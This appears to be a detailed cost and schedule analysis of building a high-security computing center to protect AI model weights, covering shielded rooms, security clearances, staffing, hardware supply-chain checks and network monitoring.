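
Builders and lawyers give conflicting advice about the cost of converting existing buildings. Strategic Solutions Unlimited says that fitting out existing space is typically the cheapest option. Stolley and colleagues warn that a retrofit may cost more than a complete rebuild, because shielding has to be built into the walls, ceilings and doors. Ordinary university construction prices suggest that both can be right, depending on the room.

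| Ordinary space | New, per sq ft | Renovated, per sq ft |
|---|---|---|
| Offices, Texas | $666 | $302 |
| Laboratories, Texas | $854 | $883 |
| Research laboratories, Virginia | $920 | $1,111 |

The Virginia prices come from the Virginia Department of General Services' *Virginia Building Construction Cost Database* (2025). Renovating an office costs less than half as much as building one, but there is no such saving for a laboratory full of pipes, ducts and heavy electrical equipment. A machine hall is more like the laboratory. The renovations in the database were also much smaller than the new buildings, which tends to raise their unit price.

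Adding the same $1,665 for protection narrows the difference between renovating and building new. A renovated office SCIF would cost about $1,970 per square foot, 16 percent less than a new one, while a renovated laboratory would cost slightly more than a new one. This assumes that protection costs the same in both cases, which favors renovation. Utilities that serve other rooms cannot cross a SCIF without special approval, so an old building may need its pipes and cables rerouted. However, existing brick or concrete walls can meet the rules if they are strong enough.

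If the shield has to continue under the floor of an operating hall, nobody can install it there with the racks in place. Stolley and colleagues expect tenants to need temporary space because renovation cannot go on while they occupy the SCIF, but a supercomputer can't move out for a year as an office can. The natural time to retrofit a hall is therefore when the center replaces its machine. A center that can't wait may do better to put up a new building beside the old one.

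### From sponsor to accreditation

A government SCIF starts with a sponsor, an agency whose accrediting official takes responsibility for the project. To get concept approval under the Pentagon's procedure, the organization that wants the room must show a clear operational need that no existing SCIF can meet. *Concept to Clearance* (2026), a presentation from the Society of American Military Engineers, places concept approval after a risk assessment, a draft construction security plan and a TEMPEST checklist, and before the request for bids.

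The construction security plan covers who may enter the site, how the project protects its drawings and how it controls the workers. The accrediting official must approve the plan before anyone awards a construction contract. The builders should be US companies that employ US citizens or permanent residents, and the alarm installers must be citizens. Builders in the United States do not generally need security clearances, but Adamo Security still lists the smaller pool of workers among the factors that raise the price and slow the schedule.

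A site security manager inspects the work as it proceeds and may photograph the insulation and shielding before the next layer covers them. When the room is ready, the manager submits the test results, drawings and checklists, and the official decides whether to accredit it.

Accreditation typically takes 12 to 18 months, according to both Area Development and Stolley and colleagues. Area Development warned in early 2025 that the new rules could double this to 24 to 36 months, as many contractors upgrade their rooms at once. Soundproof doors and power filters can take up to a year to arrive, according to Bryan Construction's *How to Build a SCIF*. Ordering them early is risky because the technical specifications advise coordinating security plans with the accrediting official before ordering materials. A late TEMPEST decision can also force expensive changes to a finished design.

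The sources do not make clear how much of the accreditation period overlaps with construction. If accreditation began only after a one-year build, the two would take 24 to 30 months at the usual pace and three to four years at the slower one, excluding design and concept approval. A center that signed a construction contract in January 2027 would then have accredited rooms between early 2029 and early 2031. Only the early end of that range would meet the SL5 task force's target of 2028 or 2029.

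### What a center can do without a sponsor

A university that wants to guard a company's model weights would struggle to get a sponsor. According to Adamo Security, a company usually gets one through a government contract that shows it needs access to classified information. Commercial model weights are not classified, and the Pentagon's criteria require a SCIF only for sensitive compartmented information, not for Secret or Top Secret material. Unless an agency gives the center intelligence work or the government classifies the weights, the center has no operational need to put on the form. A national laboratory that already does classified work is much more likely to get a sponsor, and a university might find one through a partner laboratory like the one in the University of Michigan's planned project.

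Without a sponsor, a center can still build nearly all of a secure room, because the technical specifications are public and commercial firms sell the doors, the shielding and the tests. But it cannot get the room accredited, so it may not hold sensitive compartmented information, and it is not entitled to the government's TEMPEST review. It would also have to judge the threat without the classified information that an accrediting official can use. Even the standard for the alarm system is hard to obtain, because its publisher restricts the documents to organizations involved in national industrial security. Renting an accredited room does not solve the problem, because a rented office has no space for a supercomputer. Area Development also reports that providers are few and expensive and that some agencies do not allow renting.

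A center without a sponsor can accredit its own rooms, as the SL5 draft allows, which avoids the government queue and may save a year or more. It can also exceed the ICD 705 standard more freely, since a government SCIF needs a waiver even to add protection beyond that standard. The waiver could slow a sponsored center that wanted the stricter shielding in the SL5 draft.

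## Cleared staff and the security clearance pipeline

A center with secure rooms also needs staff who are authorized to work in them. Access to TS/SCI material, which RAND uses as its benchmark for SL5, normally requires a Top Secret clearance and a further approval. The US clearance system is therefore the best available guide to how much trusted staff cost and how long it takes to get them, although the SL5 draft allows a private substitute.

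### How long a Top Secret clearance takes

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most of the government's background investigations. An applicant fills in a long form about their life, money and foreign contacts. Investigators check records and interview people who know the applicant, and then an official decides whether to grant the clearance (adjudication). In September 2026 ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site, reported that an initial Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee took 243 days on average: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to adjudicate.

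Government-wide figures are lower. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* projects 146 days from start to finish for April to June 2026, down from 220 in the summer of 2025 but still above the target of 75. The projection covers "high-risk" positions, which include those with Top Secret clearances, but leaves out the slowest tenth of cases. The investigation stage alone averaged 67 days without that tenth and 82 days with it, which implies that investigations in the slowest tenth averaged about seven months. A center that clears 21 people should expect about two such cases. Because a university's employees would normally apply as contractors, 243 days, or eight months, is the safer planning figure.

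The backlog of DCSA investigations is growing again. The Performance Accountability Council's main report shows 121,000 pending, up from 101,000 a quarter earlier. Its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* shows more than 152,000, up from a low of 98,000 in January. The council does not reconcile the two totals, but it attributes the rise to more requests from the military and other agencies and to follow-up work on alerts about people who already hold clearances. In the March 2026 minutes of NISPPAC (2026), a committee that advises the government on how contractors handle classified information, a DCSA official explained that clearing old investigations had also created a backlog in adjudication, where 3,000 Top Secret cases were waiting. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, found that average times for initial Top Secret clearances lengthened from fiscal 2022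 to 2025, so the recent improvement may not last.

The Energy Department's national laboratories use its Q clearance, which covers nuclear secrets up to the Top Secret level. The department's Top Secret-level cases took 144 to 174 days in fiscal 2024, counting only the fastest 90 percent, according to ClearanceJobs. That is close to the government-wide projection for 2026, but the department's figures are two years old.

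The investigation itself is cheap. Under DCSA's (2025) price list for the year starting in October 2026, a Top Secret investigation costs non-defense agencies, including the Energy Department, $5,890. Defense agencies pay $6,240, which includes adjudication. Inquiries abroad add $990, and priority service raises the non-defense price to $6,361. Continuous vetting, which checks records automatically for as long as a person holds the clearance, costs non-defense agencies $83.40 per person a year.

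### Why a university cannot simply apply

All of DCSA's customers are government agencies, which order investigations through interagency agreements, so a university cannot buy one even if it has the money. RAND's *The Personnel Vetting Process* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues) states that an applicant must need access for official duties and be sponsored by a government agency. Guarding a company's unclassified model weights does not count as such a duty.

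Working directly for an intelligence agency isn't a faster way to get a clearance either. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*, the agencies start vetting only after a conditional job offer and take 9 to 12 months on average, and an existing clearance may not speed this up.

The institution also needs a facility clearance, a finding that the organization itself can protect classified information. Part of the review concerns foreign ownership, control or influence. One question on the form covers any agreement with a foreign person, and an industry representative told NISPPAC that answering it takes months of internal coordination. A research university with joint laboratories and exchange programs abroad would presumably have more such agreements to report than most companies. The same representative complained that DCSA pushes universities through a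 process designed for companies. *What a Cleared Hire Really Costs*, a job-board guide, points out that a cleared institution must also employ a facility security officer, however few people it hires.

A pilot program under a 2025 defense law lets universities and small contractors do classified work on a provider's systems without building their own cleared facilities. This helps a university that needs classified computing, but not one that wants to host it. National laboratories are much better placed to become hosts because they already have cleared staff and could move some of them to a protected center. The Energy Department has nearly 121,000 cleared employees under continuous vetting (Jamison, 2026, *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*).

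### The private substitute in the SL5 draft

For organizations without government clearances, Thiergart and colleagues define five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. The operator assigns a level to every job based on how much access it gives to the protected models and critical infrastructure. Everyone fills in a private version of the SF-86, the government's disclosure form, and the employer checks it against sources a private organization may lawfully use.

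| Level | Vetting | Main obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form and baseline checks | Secrecy agreement and consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Deeper checks | Report foreign contacts; accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the applicant and references | Give notice of travel; accept that critical actions need two people |
| SenL-5 | The same interviews, with the most intensive monitoring afterward | Follow special rules for custodians of the weights; accept restrictions after leaving |

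The employer repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and even they may not enter alone. SenL-4 staff and a vendor's repair technicians need a SenL-5 escort. The escorts in the earlier example of 800 users would therefore have to come from the most heavily vetted group.

The interviews would probably not cost much. DCSA charges agencies $1,139 for an in-depth interview with the applicant and $424 for each interview with someone who knows the applicant. At those rates, interviewing one applicant and four references would cost $2,835.

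Private employers cannot order the checks of FBI investigation files ($24) or the Treasury's financial crime records ($10) on DCSA's price list. This weakens their vetting, because a foreign intelligence service that has spent years preparing an agent can give them a clean credit record and friendly references, while any trace of the agent's real employer is more likely to be in government files.

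Thiergart and colleagues call their levels the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but doubt that the levels are strong enough. They warn that organizations may need government help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal authority. A revision, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, puts a formal government partnership first because it offers the strongest assurance, and keeps the private levels as an option that needs no government involvement. Nevo proposes that two federal agencies, CISA and DCSA, develop screening for AI staff. He notes that this may require exceptions to employment law, for which nuclear regulation offers a precedent.

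Government vetting has limits too. A defense official told NISPPAC that 98 percent of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favorably. Nobody knows how many agents apply, so this figure can't be used to estimate how many are cleared. But a center with a sponsor would lose few candidates to refusal, and most of its difficulty would come from waiting for clearances.

### Staffing a post around the clock

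A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works 40 of them, so staffing one position around the clock takes 168/40 = 4.2 people. If each employee is away 20 percent of the time because of vacation, illness and training, the center needs 4.2/0.8 = 5.25 people. Under two-person integrity, two people fill the position together, which doubles the number to 10.5.

We assume that a cleared system administrator earns $140,000 a year and a cleared guard earns $75,000. These are not survey results, and actual pay varies by region and employer. Adding 40 percent for benefits, payroll taxes and overhead brings the annual cost per person to $196,000 and $105,000. At those rates, a two-person post costs about $2.1 million a year with administrators and $1.1 million with guards.

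| Two-person posts | People | All guards | Half of each | All administrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 21 | $2.2 million | $3.2 million | $4.1 million |
| Four | 42 | $4.4 million | $6.3 million | $8.2 million |
| Six | 63 | $6.6 million | $9.5 million | $12.3 million |

The cost is proportional to pay, so a center can scale the table to its own salaries. The table leaves out the analysts who watch the network. Filling six administrator posts takes 63 people, which might exceed RAND's benchmark of no more than 50 people working directly with the weights.

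A center can avoid much of this cost through its layout and hours. The SL5 draft requires two authorized people in a Red Zone but doesn't require two for every job, so two administrators with different jobs can work in the same room and each serve as the other's second person. The two posts then take 10.5 people instead of 21. This arrangement fails when one of them steps out, so the center needs a third person nearby or a rule that both leave together.

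Administrators may not need to be inside the hall at night. Keeping two there for only 40 hours a week takes 2.5 staff, allowing for absences, and costs $490,000 a year, less than a quarter of the cost of keeping two there around the clock. The center would then have to lock and alarm the hall for the other 128 hours and accept that a machine that fails on Friday evening may stay down until Monday.

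RAND's benchmark doesn't allow the same saving on guards, because it requires several of them at all times. But the two-person rule doesn't apply to guards outside the Red Zone, so each post there takes 5.25 people and costs about $550,000 a year. With four of these posts outside and one weekday pair of administrators inside, the total would be $2.7 million, compared with $6.3 million for the four mixed posts in the table. Much of the staff cost therefore depends on how the center designs the building.

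### How hiring lengthens the schedule

We assume that finding a suitable candidate takes three months. A Top Secret clearance adds eight months, for a total of 11. A new SCIF usually takes 24 to 30 months to build and accredit, so staffing need not delay the opening if the center starts hiring at least a year before it. If the center waits until the rooms are ready, they could go unused for almost a year.

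Hiring staff before they are cleared means paying people who cannot yet do the job. Over 243 days, an administrator at the assumed rate would cost about $130,000 in pay and overhead, 22 times the price of the investigation, and a guard about $70,000. For the 21 people in two mixed posts, the total is $2.1 million. A university can recover much of this by having new administrators work on its open cluster in the meantime, but it has less use for extra guards. It could also make job offers conditional on the clearance, as intelligence agencies do, and pay nothing until the clearance is granted. This would save money but risk losing good applicants, since the Performance Accountability Council reports that many qualified candidates have given up on government work because of the vetting.

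Federal agencies shorten the wait with preliminary determinations, which let a person start work before the investigation is finished. These took 24 days for high-risk positions in April to June 2026, but a person who has started work does not necessarily have access to Top Secret material. The SL5 draft also allows provisional access during private vetting if the center adds compensating safeguards.

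Hiring people who already hold clearances avoids most of the delay. Accepting a cleared worker at another organization within the Defense Department takes about two days, according to the council's supplemental metrics. However, Jamison reports that unresolved continuous-vetting alerts have kept some contractors' employees from taking up new positions, and industry representatives want DCSA to say how long it should take to resolve an alert.

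Cleared workers have other offers, so a university with a fixed salary scale may have to pay more than it is used to. A $20,000 raise for one administrator costs $28,000 a year with overhead. At that rate, the raise would take more than four and a half years to cost as much as keeping one administrator idle while waiting for a clearance, so paying extra for someone already cleared is often cheaper. But the university may have to offer its existing administrators the same raise, which would cost $560,000 a year if 20 of them received it.

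Vacancies last longer for the same reasons. If a tenth of the 42 people in four posts left each year and each replacement took 11 months, nearly four positions would be empty at any time. Four permanent spare employees to cover them would add about $600,000 a year, at the average of the two assumed costs.

Restrictions on foreign nationals add to the cost and the delay. With rare exceptions, the government grants clearances only to US citizens, so some of the administrators a center planned to transfer may be unable to apply. Suppose five of them are foreign nationals and stay on the open cluster. The center then has to recruit five others, which adds three months for those positions and $980,000 a year to the payroll. US citizens with relatives or long stays abroad can still apply, but their cases may need the $990 inquiries and will probably take longer.

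The private levels might let a center keep these employees, but Thiergart and colleagues list the screening standard for non-US citizens as an open question. They also question whether the required monitoring is feasible under California and Illinois privacy laws. Until both questions are settled, a center that relies on foreign staff should budget for replacements.

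## Checking the hardware supply chain

Shielded rooms and vetted staff protect a computer only after it arrives. If someone tampered with it before delivery, the center will install a compromised machine inside its own defenses.

### How equipment arrives compromised

A server contains several small computers besides its main processor. One of them, the management controller, lets administrators restart the server or reinstall its software remotely. Network cards, drives and many power supplies also have controllers. Each controller runs firmware, built-in software that starts before the operating system. An attacker who alters the firmware in a factory or warehouse can keep control even after the center wipes the machine and reinstalls its software, and ordinary security software may never detect the change.

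An attacker can also open a shipment and replace a part with a lookalike, or add a part to a circuit board. The most powerful attack changes the chip itself during manufacturing. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a hardware backdoor installed at that stage would bypass all the other security mechanisms.

Cables, cooling and power equipment are targets too, according to IAPS, even though they don't store the weights. An attacker can use a pump controller to shut down a hall, or hide a device in a power supply to pick up signals. The air gap and shielding make theft harder because a hidden device must still send out what it collects, but they do little against sabotage, which only requires the device to act at a certain time. GAO's *Nuclear Supply Chain* (2019) cites reports that an adversary could put malicious code into nuclear weapon components and activate it at any time.

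IAPS, which drew on 21 experts, considers components made in China especially risky but says products made elsewhere may also be vulnerable. AI data centers currently depend on some Chinese components, so China could also cut off the supply. IAPS wants governments to identify these components and then move their production to more trusted countries. A single center can ask its suppliers where they make each part, but an American-brand power supply may contain a Chinese circuit board, and the seller may not know. IAPS considers hardware supply chain attacks neglected, partly because many vendors share responsibility for defense.

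### What each check can find

No single check covers all of these attacks.

| Check | Can find | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier vetting | Hostile owners, weak security, a record of counterfeits | An honest supplier with a foreign agent on its staff |
| Tamper-evident shipping | Crates or cases that someone opened on the way | Tampering before the supplier applied the seals; well-forged seals |
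| Firmware attestation | Firmware that differs from the manufacturer's version | Added hardware; malicious firmware with a genuine signature |
| X-rays of circuit boards | Extra or substituted parts | Small changes inside a chip |
| Teardown and imaging of sample chips | Altered circuits | Tampered chips outside the sample |

In firmware attestation, a chip computes a cryptographic fingerprint of its firmware as it starts and signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the hardware. The center checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the value the manufacturer published. This requires so few resources that the center can repeat it on every chip at every start, but it relies entirely on the manufacturer. A state that had stolen the manufacturer's signing key could produce firmware that passes.

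Imaging does not rely on the manufacturer's signature, but it is slow and needs something to compare the image with. Chip makers rarely share their designs, so the laboratory may have to compare one chip with another. That can expose a chip that differs from the rest, but if the attacker altered the whole production run, all the chips will match.

Thiergart and colleagues ask for most of these checks, and take the details from NIST's supply-chain guidance. The center would keep an inventory of its suppliers ranked by how critical they are, assess them continuously, and extend its security requirements to their subcontractors. It would inspect critical hardware with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests before first use and periodically afterward. It would also test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, to confirm that they block the host computer from accessing protected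 memory and reject unsigned firmware. This last test shows whether the security features work, but doesn't rule out tampering.

### How the nuclear weapons laboratories do it

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, is a useful case because it buys commercial supercomputers and expects states to attack its suppliers. It oversees three weapons design laboratories, four production plants and a test site, all run by contractors.

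The Department of Energy's main program against tampering with nuclear weapons is Nuclear Enterprise Assurance. The department's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification* describes teams of specialists from all the weapons sites who look for ways an adversary could subvert a weapon or the equipment used to design, build and test it. They work with counterintelligence officials and learn from organizations that develop lawful offensive capabilities. The program also develops tools, writes policy and trains staff. In fiscal 2027 it is due to examine infrastructure, physical security and information technology at every site.

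The program received $75.0 million in fiscal 2025 and $117.2 million in fiscal 2026. The Department of Energy requested $121.0 million for fiscal 2027 and projects $150.2 million for 2031. The 2027 request is less than half a percent of the $27.4 billion weapons budget, but it averages about $15 million for each of the eight sites. The program aims to make weapons and equipment "demonstrably free from adversarial subversion," which is very hard to achieve given how much each check can miss. The budget document doesn't include the number of assessments the teams complete or their findings, so an outsider cannot judge how close the teams are to that goal.

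According to GAO, the laboratories' contractors are not bound by the same purchasing rules as federal agencies and may keep lists of approved suppliers to avoid risky ones. They check a company's ownership or management using public data, review the quality of its work, and audit it from time to time. If a supplier may have hidden foreign ties, the department's intelligence office can investigate in depth. A university could keep a similar list, but it could not have the intelligence office investigate suppliers.

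In December 2013, Congress gave the Secretary of Energy the power to exclude a supplier without giving a reason and without review by a federal court. GAO found that the department had never used this power as of August 2019. Officials had identified software companies with ties to foreign countries of concern, but said that excluding a supplier this way could take six months or longer. Each exclusion would also apply to only one purchase, leaving the supplier's existing contracts in place. The power was due to lapse in June 2023. The department's experience suggests that a center should settle its supplier list before it asks for bids, because removing a bidder later can delay the whole purchase.

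GAO has also found gaps in oversight. Defense One (2022) reports that NNSA requires its contractors to oversee their subcontractors' cybersecurity, but three of the seven contractors said their contracts didn't make them responsible for this. GAO also recommended, in a review of the explosives program, that NNSA finalize a policy for reviewing supplier risks. NNSA expected to finish by the end of May 2025, and GAO lists the recommendation as open. Since even nuclear weapons contractors disagree about who checks the subcontractors, a university's purchasing office will need to have that duty written into the contract.

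The supercomputers come from commercial vendors. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), was a $600 million purchase. GAO's *High-Performance Computing* criticized NNSA for letting the contractor that managed the purchase also analyze the alternatives, although NNSA policy required an independent analysis. The laboratory planned to benchmark El Capitan and test it for correctness and reliability before moving it into the classified environment, according to an LLNL milestone report. Such tests find faulty parts, but they would miss a hidden device that stays inactive.

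Los Alamos National Laboratory is buying a machine called Mission, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise and NVIDIA will build. The laboratory's *RFP Technical Requirements Document for ATS-5* (September 2024) has sections on system security and on testing before delivery, after delivery and at acceptance. StorageNewsletter's *SC25* reports an expected start of operation in 2027. Even an experienced buyer of classified computers therefore needs about three years from the request for bids to operation.

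### Testing the power and cooling equipment

For power and cooling equipment, the closest public model is CyTRICS (Cyber Testing for Resilient Industrial Control Systems), an Energy Department program. It selects critical components used in the energy industry, tests them for weaknesses and tells the manufacturers what it finds, according to *Energy Cyber Sense (ECS)* (2026), a slide deck from the National Association of State Energy Officials. Data centers use similar controllers for their pumps, chillers and switchgear, so a center could benefit from fixes that the program prompts.

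The center shouldn't expect CyTRICS to test its equipment soon. The Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response FY 2027 Congressional Justification* sets a target of testing 10 percent more systems each year. At that rate, the number would double in about seven years. The document gives no count of systems tested and no separate budget for CyTRICS, which shares a $70 million request with utility upgrades, training and site assessments. Funding for the wider category that includes this work would fall from $128 million to $97 million, so even the 10 percent target may be optimistic. The new priorities are oil, gas and nuclear equipment.

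The center could instead put systems such as the cooling controllers on their own network, with no link to the computers. A compromised pump could then cause an outage but would have no direct route to the weights. The separate network would cost far less than testing every model of pump.

### What AI chips lack

An AI chip normally takes instructions from a host processor in the same server. Thiergart and colleagues want the chip to protect the weights even if an attacker controls that host. The chip would receive encrypted data and block the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting the data. It would encrypt the results before restoring the host's access. The chip would also encrypt its traffic with other chips and run only firmware signed by the manufacturer.

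Commercial chips do only part of this. The example in the March 2026 draft is NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, whose memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area inside the host processor. An attacker who breaks into that area can also undermine the AI chip's protection, so the center has to trust two complex products. Later chips may have narrowed the gap, but Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether suitable ones will be available in time.

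AI chips can be built to control their own memory isolation without relying on the host processor. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that works this way, but it is not yet a product that a center can order.

The other gap is tamper protection. The weights have to be unencrypted while the chip computes with them, so someone who can probe the working chip may be able to read them. Under the draft, chips would detect such an attempt and possibly erase their secrets. Commercial vendors exclude physical attacks from their threat models. Guards and two-person integrity partly make up for this once the machine is in the hall, but they can't protect a chip on its way there.

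The US government has sometimes declined to share its anti-tamper technology because it is sensitive. Nevo proposes that agencies license or release more of it and pay for its use in commercial chips. The Trusted Foundry program, a government scheme for secure chip manufacturing, is open to private companies only if they have government contracts. A national laboratory is more likely than a university to be able to use either.

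### Why a center has to wait for better chips

After tapeout, when the chip maker sends a finished design to the factory, a buyer's request for device-controlled memory isolation can only be met in the next chip. Thiergart and colleagues therefore advise buyers to approach vendors while the architecture can still be changed.

A research center has little influence at that stage. Leading AI companies use clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, according to IAPS. An order for 4,000 chips would be 2 percent of one cluster of 200,000, and vendors are unlikely to redesign a product for it. National laboratories have somewhat more influence. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) says it codesigned the Mission system for weapons work, but tailoring a system to its programs doesn't show that the laboratory can dictate the security design of NVIDIA's chips.

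Paying more would not remove the delay. If a new feature takes three years to go from architecture to chips that a center can buy, and vendors began in January 2027, the center could order in early 2030, after the SL5 task force's target of 2028 or 2029. Commissioning its own chip would cost far more and would still involve design, manufacturing and testing. Government research money would help the next generation of chips at best, since the research Nevo proposes is meant to turn laboratory work into commercial products. The center's best hope is that larger buyers have already asked vendors for the feature. Chip providers take part in the SL5 task force, so some of this work may have started.

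This delay applies only to a center that follows the SL5 draft. RAND considers proven technology enough to run finished models. That view is plausible for network attacks, because an attacker would first have to reach a host inside an air-gapped hall. It is less reassuring if someone compromised the host before delivery, which is when an independent AI chip matters most. A center could reasonably open with current chips, inspect the host computers with particular care, and buy better chips when it next replaces its machine.

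### What the checks might cost

Most of the checks take staff time, but taking chips apart also destroys them. If an attacker tampered with *k* chips and the center examines a randomly chosen fraction *f* of the delivery, the chance of examining at least one tampered chip is about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. Suppose a $200 million machine has 4,000 AI chips, each costing $30,000 to replace, and an attacker tampered with ten of them. To have an even chance of examining at least one tampered chip, the center would have to take apart about 270 chips, which would cost about $8 million to replace.

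| Chips destroyed | Chance of including a tampered chip | Replacement cost | Share of machine price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10% | $1.2 million | 0.6% |
| 400 | 65% | $12 million | 6% |
| 1,040 | 95% | $31 million | 16% |

These odds hold only if the laboratory can recognize a tampered chip. They also don't account for the laboratory's labor, which would be substantial for 1,040 complex chips. Teardown is therefore a poor defense against an attacker who alters a few chips for one customer. It works better against an attacker who alters a whole production run, because every sampled chip would carry the change, but the laboratory would need a trusted design for comparison. A center on a normal budget should take apart only a few chips and spend more on checks that cover every server, such as X-rays and attestation.

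Four inspectors for a year would cost about $800,000, assuming each costs the same $196,000 as the cleared administrator discussed earlier. Adding $1 million for X-ray equipment and outside laboratory work, plus the cost of 40 destroyed chips, brings the total to $3 million, or 1.5 percent of the machine's price. With 400 destroyed chips, the total is nearly $14 million, or 7 percent, not counting the extra laboratory work for the additional chips. It is reasonable to budget 1.5 to 7 percent on top of the hardware cost, but this range is based on these assumptions, not on suppliers' quotes.

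Spending at the weapons laboratories provides a rough comparison. The Department of Energy's *Laboratory Table* (2026) requests $26.2 million for Livermore's share of Nuclear Enterprise Assurance in fiscal 2027, up from $10.0 million in 2025. At the 2027 level, annual spending would equal about 4 percent of El Capitan's price. But the money mainly protects nuclear weapons and supporting equipment, so checking one supercomputer should cost much less.

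The range does not include chips with the missing security features, because a center cannot get a meaningful quote for a product that no vendor has agreed to make. An estimate should leave the cost of these chips blank and include the wait for them in the schedule.

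## What continuous monitoring and red-teaming cost

Hardware checks will miss some tampering, so a center also has to watch its network for intruders and keep testing its defenses. The best public price comes from the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a US Defense Department program for contractors, including universities, that handle sensitive but unclassified defense information. Its top level, Level 3, is meant for data that advanced, often state-backed intruders want, but it is much less demanding than SL5.

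### What CMMC Level 3 requires

Level 1 has 15 basic requirements. Level 2 has 110, which NIST wrote for "controlled unclassified information," a category that includes some defense-funded research. Level 3 adds 24 more from a stricter NIST catalogue. The Defense Department published the levels and their estimated costs in the Federal Register (2024). A second rule, in the Federal Register (2025), brought the levels into defense contracts starting November 10, 2025.

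Four of the 24 added requirements deal most directly with monitoring and testing.

| Requirement | What the organization must do |
|---|---|
| Security operations center | Monitor its systems around the clock; staff may work remotely or on call |
| Incident response team | Be able to deploy a team within 24 hours |
| Threat hunting | Search for intruders that existing defenses missed, at irregular intervals and whenever there are signs of trouble |
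| Penetration testing | Attack its own systems at least once a year and after significant security changes, using both automated tools and experts |

Threat hunters assume that an intruder is already inside the network and look for traces, such as an administrator's account copying files at 3 a.m. This matters against state-level attackers because a careful intruder may never set off an alarm.

An organization must pass a Level 2 assessment by an outside firm before it can apply for Level 3. A Defense Department team then does the Level 3 assessment. Both certifications last three years, and the organization must confirm every year that it still complies.

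### What the government expects it to cost

The Defense Department's estimates in the Federal Register differ greatly by the size of the organization.

| Cost | Large organization | Small organization |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 hardware, software and labor, one-off | $21.1 million | $2.7 million |
| Level 3 upkeep, per year | $4.12 million | $490,000 |
| Level 3 assessment, every three years | $39,021 | $9,050 |
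| Level 2 outside assessment, every three years | $112,345 | $101,752 |

Over five years, with assessments in the first and fourth years, the total is about $42 million for a large organization and $5.4 million for a small one. The assessments make up less than 1 percent of the large organization's total. For the Level 2 assessment, the department assumes that a large organization hires five outside assessors for a combined 200 hours, at $260 an hour, and spends slightly more than their fee on its own staff's time.

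The department notes that the cost depends on the size and complexity of the network being assessed. Although a university is a large organization, the closed part of its computing center may be small. A center that kept the protected work on a separate network with 50 users would probably pay an amount between the two estimates.

These figures are average estimates from government specialists, not records of actual spending. The department gives the $21.1 million as a single sum, so an outsider cannot tell how much of it pays for monitoring. It also expected few organizations to need Level 3. Its worked example for the program's second year has five large organizations and 45 small ones.

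The estimates also leave out the cost of meeting the 110 Level 2 requirements, because defense contractors have had to meet them since the end of 2017. Several people who commented on the proposed rule thought the department should have counted it. Few figures have been published for what universities spend on Level 2, and university security budgets rarely list it separately. A center that follows NIST's guidance for research computing would have less work left to do, because NIST derived the 110 requirements from the same moderate baseline. If the remaining work took three full-time engineers, at the $196,000 a year assumed earlier for a cleared administrator, staffing would cost about $590,000 a year, not including equipment.

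### Why passing Level 3 is not SL5

CMMC protects information on networks that stay connected to the outside world. A center can pass Level 3 without an air gap, a shielded room, armed guards or a limit on how fast data can leave. It doesn't have to X-ray its circuit boards, and its administrators may work alone and without security clearances.

CMMC and RAND's SL5 benchmark also have different standards for success. CMMC assessors check whether the organization has met each requirement, and they can grant a conditional pass that allows up to 180 days to fix a limited set of gaps. Under SL5, the whole system fails if any single security layer fails. A center could have all its Level 3 documents in order and still be breached by an attacker who bribes an administrator.

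The spending is still useful because an SL5 center also needs monitoring, threat hunting and incident response. But the center has to organize them differently, since the Level 3 allowance for remote staff is of little use inside an air gap.

### Staffing a monitoring center inside an air gap

The Defense Department assumes that small organizations will outsource much of their security work, but an SL5 center can't outsource its monitoring. A commercial firm, which spreads the cost of its night shift among many clients, would need a continuous stream of logs from the protected network, and RAND's limits on outgoing data rule that out. The analysts therefore have to work inside that network and need the highest level of vetting.

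At the staffing ratios and pay assumed earlier, the options compare as follows.

| Monitoring team | People | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two analysts on weekdays, on call at other times | 2.5 | $490,000 |
| One analyst around the clock | 5.25 | $1.0 million |
| Two analysts around the clock | 10.5 | $2.1 million |
| Two analysts around the clock and four threat hunters | 14.5 | $2.8 million |
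| RAND's security team for SL4 and above | About 100 | $19.6 million |

One analyst around the clock is enough only if another authorized person, such as an administrator, is always in the room. If the center already pays for such an administrator, the second person adds no further cost. RAND's figure covers much more than monitoring and is meant for AI companies, which also have to protect offices, laptops and a large body of their own code. A center that hosts one finished model could presumably manage with far fewer than 100 people, but nobody has published a tested number.

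It isn't clear whether the Defense Department's $4.12 million a year includes the analysts' pay. The department defines this item as recurring fees and the labor for "technology refresh," which sounds more like replacing equipment than monitoring. If the pay is extra, keeping two analysts on duty around the clock would bring the annual cost for a large organization to about $6.2 million.

A staffed monitoring center can still miss an attack. *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (The Hacker News, August 2026) reported on tests by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Its red teams gained control of the systems that manage accounts and access (domain-level control) at two critical infrastructure organizations. Only one of the two monitoring teams detected and contained the initial intrusion. Two cases are too few to establish an average, but they show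 why a center should pay somebody to attack it before relying on its own analysts.

### What a serious red team costs

An ordinary penetration test looks for weaknesses in a system, often with the defenders' knowledge. A red team imitates a particular adversary and tries to reach a goal, such as copying the weights, without being noticed, which takes much longer. Under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, banks that regulators select must undergo a red-team test at least every three years, and the attack phase must last at least 12 weeks.

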